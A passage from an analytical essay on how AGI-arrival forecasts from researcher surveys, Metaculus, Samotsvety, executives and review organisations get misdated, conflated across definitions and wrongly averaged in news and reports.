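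In February 2026, Dilmegani gave three separate answers: the 2040s from surveys of researchers, around the 2030s from forecasting platforms, and the next few years from entrepreneurs. By November he had replaced them with one, between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Most of the 10,000 predictions come from survey respondents, and no survey in the table has a 50% date before 2040. The new answer therefore comes from the platforms and the executives, but the title suggests that it sums up all 10,000.

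### News stories built on the collection

Large outlets have reported Dilmegani's analysis as a finding about scientists. According to Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers "suggested AGI will be achieved by 2040 at the latest". The researchers' median date for every task was 2047, and a median is not a latest date because it leaves an even chance that the event comes later. The wrong year probably came from an earlier version of Dilmegani's analysis, which now gives 2047.

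The 2026 in Live Science's headline is the earliest year that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had named for powerful AI. Below the headline, the outlet misreports a survey date, writing that scientists generally expect AGI before 2040. A reader who stops there won't learn that most of the surveys pointed to the late 2040s or later.

Popular Mechanics' *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 3 Months, Scientists Suggest* covered the same analysis. The blogger intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted the story that September under the headline *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. In the text, Amodei is the one who expects AGI in about six months, while most respondents expect it within half a century. The headline writers attributed his date to "scientists". The change from six months to three looks like a countdown to 2026, which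 would mean someone read "as early as 2026" as a deadline.

Mistakes in a collection also spread to the writers who rely on it. Dilmegani reports that in January 2026 Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong competitive record, gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041. The figures are correct, but Samotsvety (2023) published them in January 2023, when 2026 was three years away. With the wrong date, the 10% looks like a one-in-ten chance of AGI within months. Two other articles, one on the technology site TechBullion and one on the British finance site ABC Money, repeat the January 2026 date.

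### Experts at one end, a website at the other

Vera Calloway writes in TechBullion that the median expert estimate for AGI six years ago was 2060 to 2070 and that by early 2026 "that number has collapsed to 2033". The 2033 figure is the Metaculus median, so she is comparing an estimate from experts with one from a platform that anyone can join.

If she had compared researchers with researchers, using the newest results then available, the date would have moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. That 14-year fall is about half the smallest one in her version. The Metaculus date had a large and genuine fall, from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033. She reports it a few lines later but attributes the rapid change of mind to "the expert community".

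Calloway also writes that the compression "is accelerating", although Metaculus's median for the general question had just moved more than two years the other way. She gives the 2023 survey's 50% date as 2040 instead of 2047, which makes the researchers seem closer to the executives than they were. She does discuss the problems with definitions, and at one point suggests that the question itself may be malformed, but her opening comparison depends on ignoring those problems.

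ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* states in its subtitle that Stanford researchers believe AGI is only three years away, but no Stanford researcher makes that forecast in the article. Its connections to Stanford are Fei-Fei Li, introduced as a former head of Stanford's AI lab, and a Stanford web address given as a reference. Li is one of six prize winners who are said to believe that AI has already reached human level in some cognitive tasks. The forecasts closest to three years come from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ("three to five") and Amodei ("two to three").

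The article's table puts all of these in one column:

| Row in ABC Money's table | What kind of figure it is |
|---|---|
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun: already at human level in key cognitive tasks | A judgement about the present |
| Altman: "confident we know how to build AGI" | No date |
| Amodei: likely by 2026–2027 | A range without a stated probability |
| Hassabis: probably three to five years away | A range counted from an unstated day |
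| Academic researchers: 50% between 2040 and 2050 | A spread of medians from several surveys |
| Samotsvety: 10% by 2026, 50% by 2041 | Two points on a curve, misdated by three years |
| Metaculus: about November 2033 | A median |

A list like this can be useful if each row includes its event, date and probability. ABC Money gives one definition for the whole table, AI that matches or surpasses people "across virtually all tasks", but the forecasters in the Samotsvety and Metaculus rows answered questions with quite different criteria.

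### The average of 2027, 2033 and 2047

The next step after a mixed list is to average it. With the executives' 2027, the Metaculus date from early 2026 and the researchers' 2047, the sum is

(2027 + 2033 + 2047) / 3 ≈ 2036

The average of the three dates, 2036, is not a forecast of anything, because each date is for a different event. The year 2027 is an early possibility for what Amodei calls powerful AI, 2033 is the median for a system that passes four tests, and 2047 is the median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

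The same researchers also gave a date for the automation of every occupation, and there is no obvious reason to leave it out:

(2027 + 2033 + 2047 + 2116) / 4 ≈ 2056

Adding the fourth date, 2116, moves the average 20 years later, although no one has changed their forecast and the date comes from a survey already included in the average. A writer can therefore get an earlier or later average by choosing whether to include 2116.

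The weights are just as arbitrary. A simple average gives one executive as much influence as the whole survey. If each person counts equally instead, with one executive, 1,900 Metaculus users and 2,778 researchers, the average is 2041. Only 1,714 of the researchers gave a usable answer about every task, and leaving out the other researchers changes the average to 2040.

Averaging whole forecast distributions is normally better than averaging dates, but it would not solve the problem here, because the three forecasts are about different events. For any given year, the average would be the chance that one of the three events, picked at random, has happened by then. That probability is well defined, but it is hard to think of a decision for which anyone would need it.

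Writers who doubt that AGI is near also mix dates, in ways that make it look further away. In the forum thread *The case for AGI by 2030*, one of them answers company leaders' claims with AI experts' date of 2116 for the automation of all human jobs and superforecasters' date of 2081. The survey behind the 2116 date also gave a date of 2047 for the automation of all tasks, rather than all occupations. The 2081 date probably comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament's question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters' median on the tournament's question about "advanced AI" was 2060. Using 2047 and 2060 would still have supported the writer's point that outsiders expect AGI later than the executives do.

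### When pooling is sound

Pooling forecasts makes sense when they were made at about the same time and concern the same event, when each forecaster gives several points on a probability curve instead of one year, and when whoever combines the forecasts publishes the weights.

The Samotsvety forecast that Dilmegani misdated meets all of these conditions. The team met on 21 January 2023, and eight members forecast when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and can consult experts. The AI passes if at least half the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants. To avoid disputes over edge cases, Samotsvety told the forecasters to follow the spirit of this definition.

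Each forecaster gave a probability for three years and a year for three probabilities. Samotsvety then combined the probabilities in three ways, all with equal weights:

| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 30% | 62% | 80% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |

The choice of averaging method has little effect here, including on the median date. The eight forecasters' individual medians have a mean of 2041 and a median of 2038, and a straight line through the averaged probabilities crosses 50% in about 2042. The results are similar because the forecasters gave similar dates, with individual medians between 2034 and 2060.

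Samotsvety's average year for a 90% chance of AGI, 2164, is misleading because it leaves out two of the eight forecasters. Dilmegani reports it as a 90% probability of AGI by then. Those two gave no year because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving, and put the total chance of AGI at 80% to 90%. A probability curve averaged over all eight would reach 90% later, if at all.

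Pooling forecasts well also does not make them accurate. Samotsvety warns that its track record comes mostly from questions on geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

The research group Epoch AI had asked for the forecast for its review of AI timelines, which drew on sources that were less alike. Epoch's staff scored each source for trustworthiness and published the resulting weights. They kept five formal models separate from five forecasts based on judgement, because the forecasters may already have taken the models into account.

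Epoch combined the judgement-based forecasts, giving 40% of the weight to Samotsvety, 23% to Metaculus, 17% to the researcher Ajeya Cotra, 12% to the researcher Holden Karnofsky and 8% to ESPAI's 2022 wave. It used a geometric mean of the odds and got a median of 2045, with a 57% chance by 2050. A plain average of the probabilities, with the same weights, also gives 57%.

The formal models had medians ranging from 2052 to beyond 3000, and the weighted average of their probabilities reached 50% in 2089. This date depends heavily on the weights. If all five models had counted equally, the average chance by 2100 would have been 44%, putting the median after 2100. Epoch advises taking the combined dates "with a large pinch of salt" for this reason, and because the sources "forecast slightly different things". But readers who disagree with the weights can change them and see the effect, which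 Dilmegani's chart does not allow.

### A wrong definition in a specialist report

Researchers who study forecasts also mix up the events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the April 2026 review from the policy research organisation RAND, defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in two ways. The summary defines it as machines that outperform people at every task, which is close to ESPAI's wording but omits the condition on cost. The chapter on definitions uses Müller and Bostrom's easier-to-meet definition from 2012–13, which covers only most professions.

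Surveys have used both definitions, so listing them would be fine, but the chapter on forecasting methods attaches Müller and Bostrom's wording to ESPAI's results. It states that researchers' dates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about the full automation of labor or about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical human. ESPAI's question was about every task, and its respondents never saw the phrase about most professions.

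The error hides the puzzle in the survey, a gap of 69 years between the dates for automating every task and every occupation, which Grace and colleagues could not explain. A long gap would not be surprising if one group had dated the automation of *most* professions and the other the automation of *all* occupations. The error also makes the surveyed researchers seem more conservative than they were, because a reader will think they expected AI to need until 2047 just to match typical workers in most jobs.

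RAND's summary also misdescribes the other ESPAI event, full automation of labor. It describes this as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey's 2116 date is for feasibility alone. The summary therefore treats a capability date as a deployment date, even though the review itself recommends separating capability, deployment and the transformation of society.

The researchers disclose that language models drafted most of the text and that people checked and revised it. They list "conflated distinct concepts" among the faults they had to correct in the drafts, so they may have missed this one, though a human could easily have made the same mistake. Each co-author also checked every reference, but that would not have caught the problem because the survey citation and the 69-year gap are both genuine. RAND's main advice, to plan for a range of scenarios instead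 of a single date, doesn't depend on either definition.

### Keeping the sources apart

Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, reviews forecasts from five groups: company leaders, published AI researchers, Metaculus users, the superforecasters of the 2022 tournament, and Samotsvety. It lists each group's date, definition, strengths and weaknesses separately. For example, the leaders know most about the next generation of systems but have an incentive to hype their work. The researchers understand the technology but have no special skill at forecasting, and in 2022 they expected that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until about 2027.

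Todd's table compares the years by which each group sees a 25% chance of AGI, which avoids comparing the early end of one forecast with the middle of another. The dates are 2026 for company leaders, about 2032 for researchers, 2027 for Metaculus, 2047 for the superforecasters and about 2029 for Samotsvety. Todd inferred the leaders' date from their statements that AGI would arrive in two to five years, which gave no 25% point.

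Todd gives some weight to each of the five groups instead of averaging their dates. He concludes that experts think AGI before 2030 is "a realistic possibility", but many think it will take much longer. This conclusion is vague, but all five sources support it.

Todd's review misstates some of the definitions. It describes HLMI as AI that does every task "better or more cheaply" than people, but the survey's definition uses "and". Todd's wording would include a machine that did every task cheaply but badly. He also lists the superforecasters and Samotsvety as using Metaculus's four-part definition, but Samotsvety used only a Turing test, and the superforecasters' tournament had a video game in place of the model car.

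Todd has also updated only part of the review. The text gives the Metaculus forecast from February 2026, a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, but the table still has the January 2025 figure of 2027. Someone who copies the table will give a date two years earlier than someone who copies the paragraph above it.

### Mapping everyone to one definition

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* puts 15 forecasters on one chart, with medians and approximate confidence intervals at four times between about 2023 and April 2026. They include Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Hassabis, Todd, the Metaculus community and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI tools for research and forecasting. The chart uses the same event for every forecaster, that "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans", although the paper's title has "all" instead of "most".

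FutureSearch admits that for some of these people the definition is "a bit of a stretch" and that it included everyone it judged close enough. That judgement involves several separate decisions. Kokotajlo's AGI has to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is harder than automating most cognitive labor, so his date should probably be earlier on this chart than in his own posts. Metaculus's general question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, which is not cognitive labor, so FutureSearch has to decide whether to remove that requirement and how many years to subtract if it does. Amodei had not given a median, at least in his essays, so his position on the chart must be an interpretation of phrases such as "a very strong chance".

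Each of these adjustments could easily shift a date by a few years, and many of the differences between forecasters on such a chart are no larger than that. The chart is therefore a poor guide to whether Hassabis expects AGI before or after Lifland does.

It is a better guide to how each person's view has changed. Suppose a forecaster's published date always differs by the same g years from the date she would give for FutureSearch's definition. If she published 2035 one year and 2031 the next, her dates for that definition would be 2035 − g and 2031 − g, which are four years apart whatever g is. A mismatch between definitions therefore distorts comparisons between people, but not comparisons of one person's dates over time, as long as her own definition stays the same.

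Unlike ESPAI's waves, the chart also follows the same people over time. Most of their dates moved earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated chose an earlier date. FutureSearch rounds the forecasts to the four dates on the chart, so an update from January 2026 can appear under "late 2025". Because forecasts changed direction within a few months, this rounding could assign an update to the wrong period.

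### What a rough comparison can support

These comparisons are easy to criticise but hard to do without. Few people will read the conditions of six questions, and a voter or school governor who asks when AGI is coming deserves some answer. Todd argues that a rough answer is enough for many decisions. If 30% of experts said that your plane was going to explode and 70% said that it wasn't, you would not treat their disagreement as a reason to board. For decisions like that, it is enough to know that a substantial share of informed people take an early date seriously, and differences in definition have little effect on that.

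Rough comparison can also support a claim about direction, provided that each source is set beside its own earlier forecasts:

| Source | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, every task | 2060 (2022) | 2042 (2024) |
| Metaculus, general AI | About 2070 (2020) | November 2030 (October 2026) |
| Samotsvety | 32% by late 2042 (2022) | 50% by 2041 (January 2023) |

The dates from all three sources moved earlier, although the sources use different events and different people. A change of wording cannot explain this, because ESPAI kept its question nearly the same and Metaculus changed only some of its criteria. The shared movement is evidence of a real change in expectations, but averaging the dates would not show which date is correct, because the error in each source is unknown. The size of the move also differed, at 18 years in the survey and about 40 on Metaculus.

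RAND's review calls the directional signal "robust" because independent methods agree, but the methods are less independent than that suggests. The researchers, the Metaculus users and the professional forecasters all watched the release of ChatGPT and read much of the same commentary. Some people also contributed to more than one forecast. Eli Lifland, for example, helped with Samotsvety's forecast, co-wrote *AI 2027* and has his own line on FutureSearch's chart. The agreement is good evidence that people who follow AI reacted to the same events in the same way, but weaker evidence that their reaction was right.

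A claim that forecasts are moving earlier or later also needs a start and end date. Most of these sources moved earlier between 2022 and late 2026, but Metaculus and several of the best-known forecasters moved later between early 2025 and early 2026. Kokotajlo was an exception to the longer trend, as his median for AGI moved from 2027 at the end of 2022 to about mid-2029 in April 2026.
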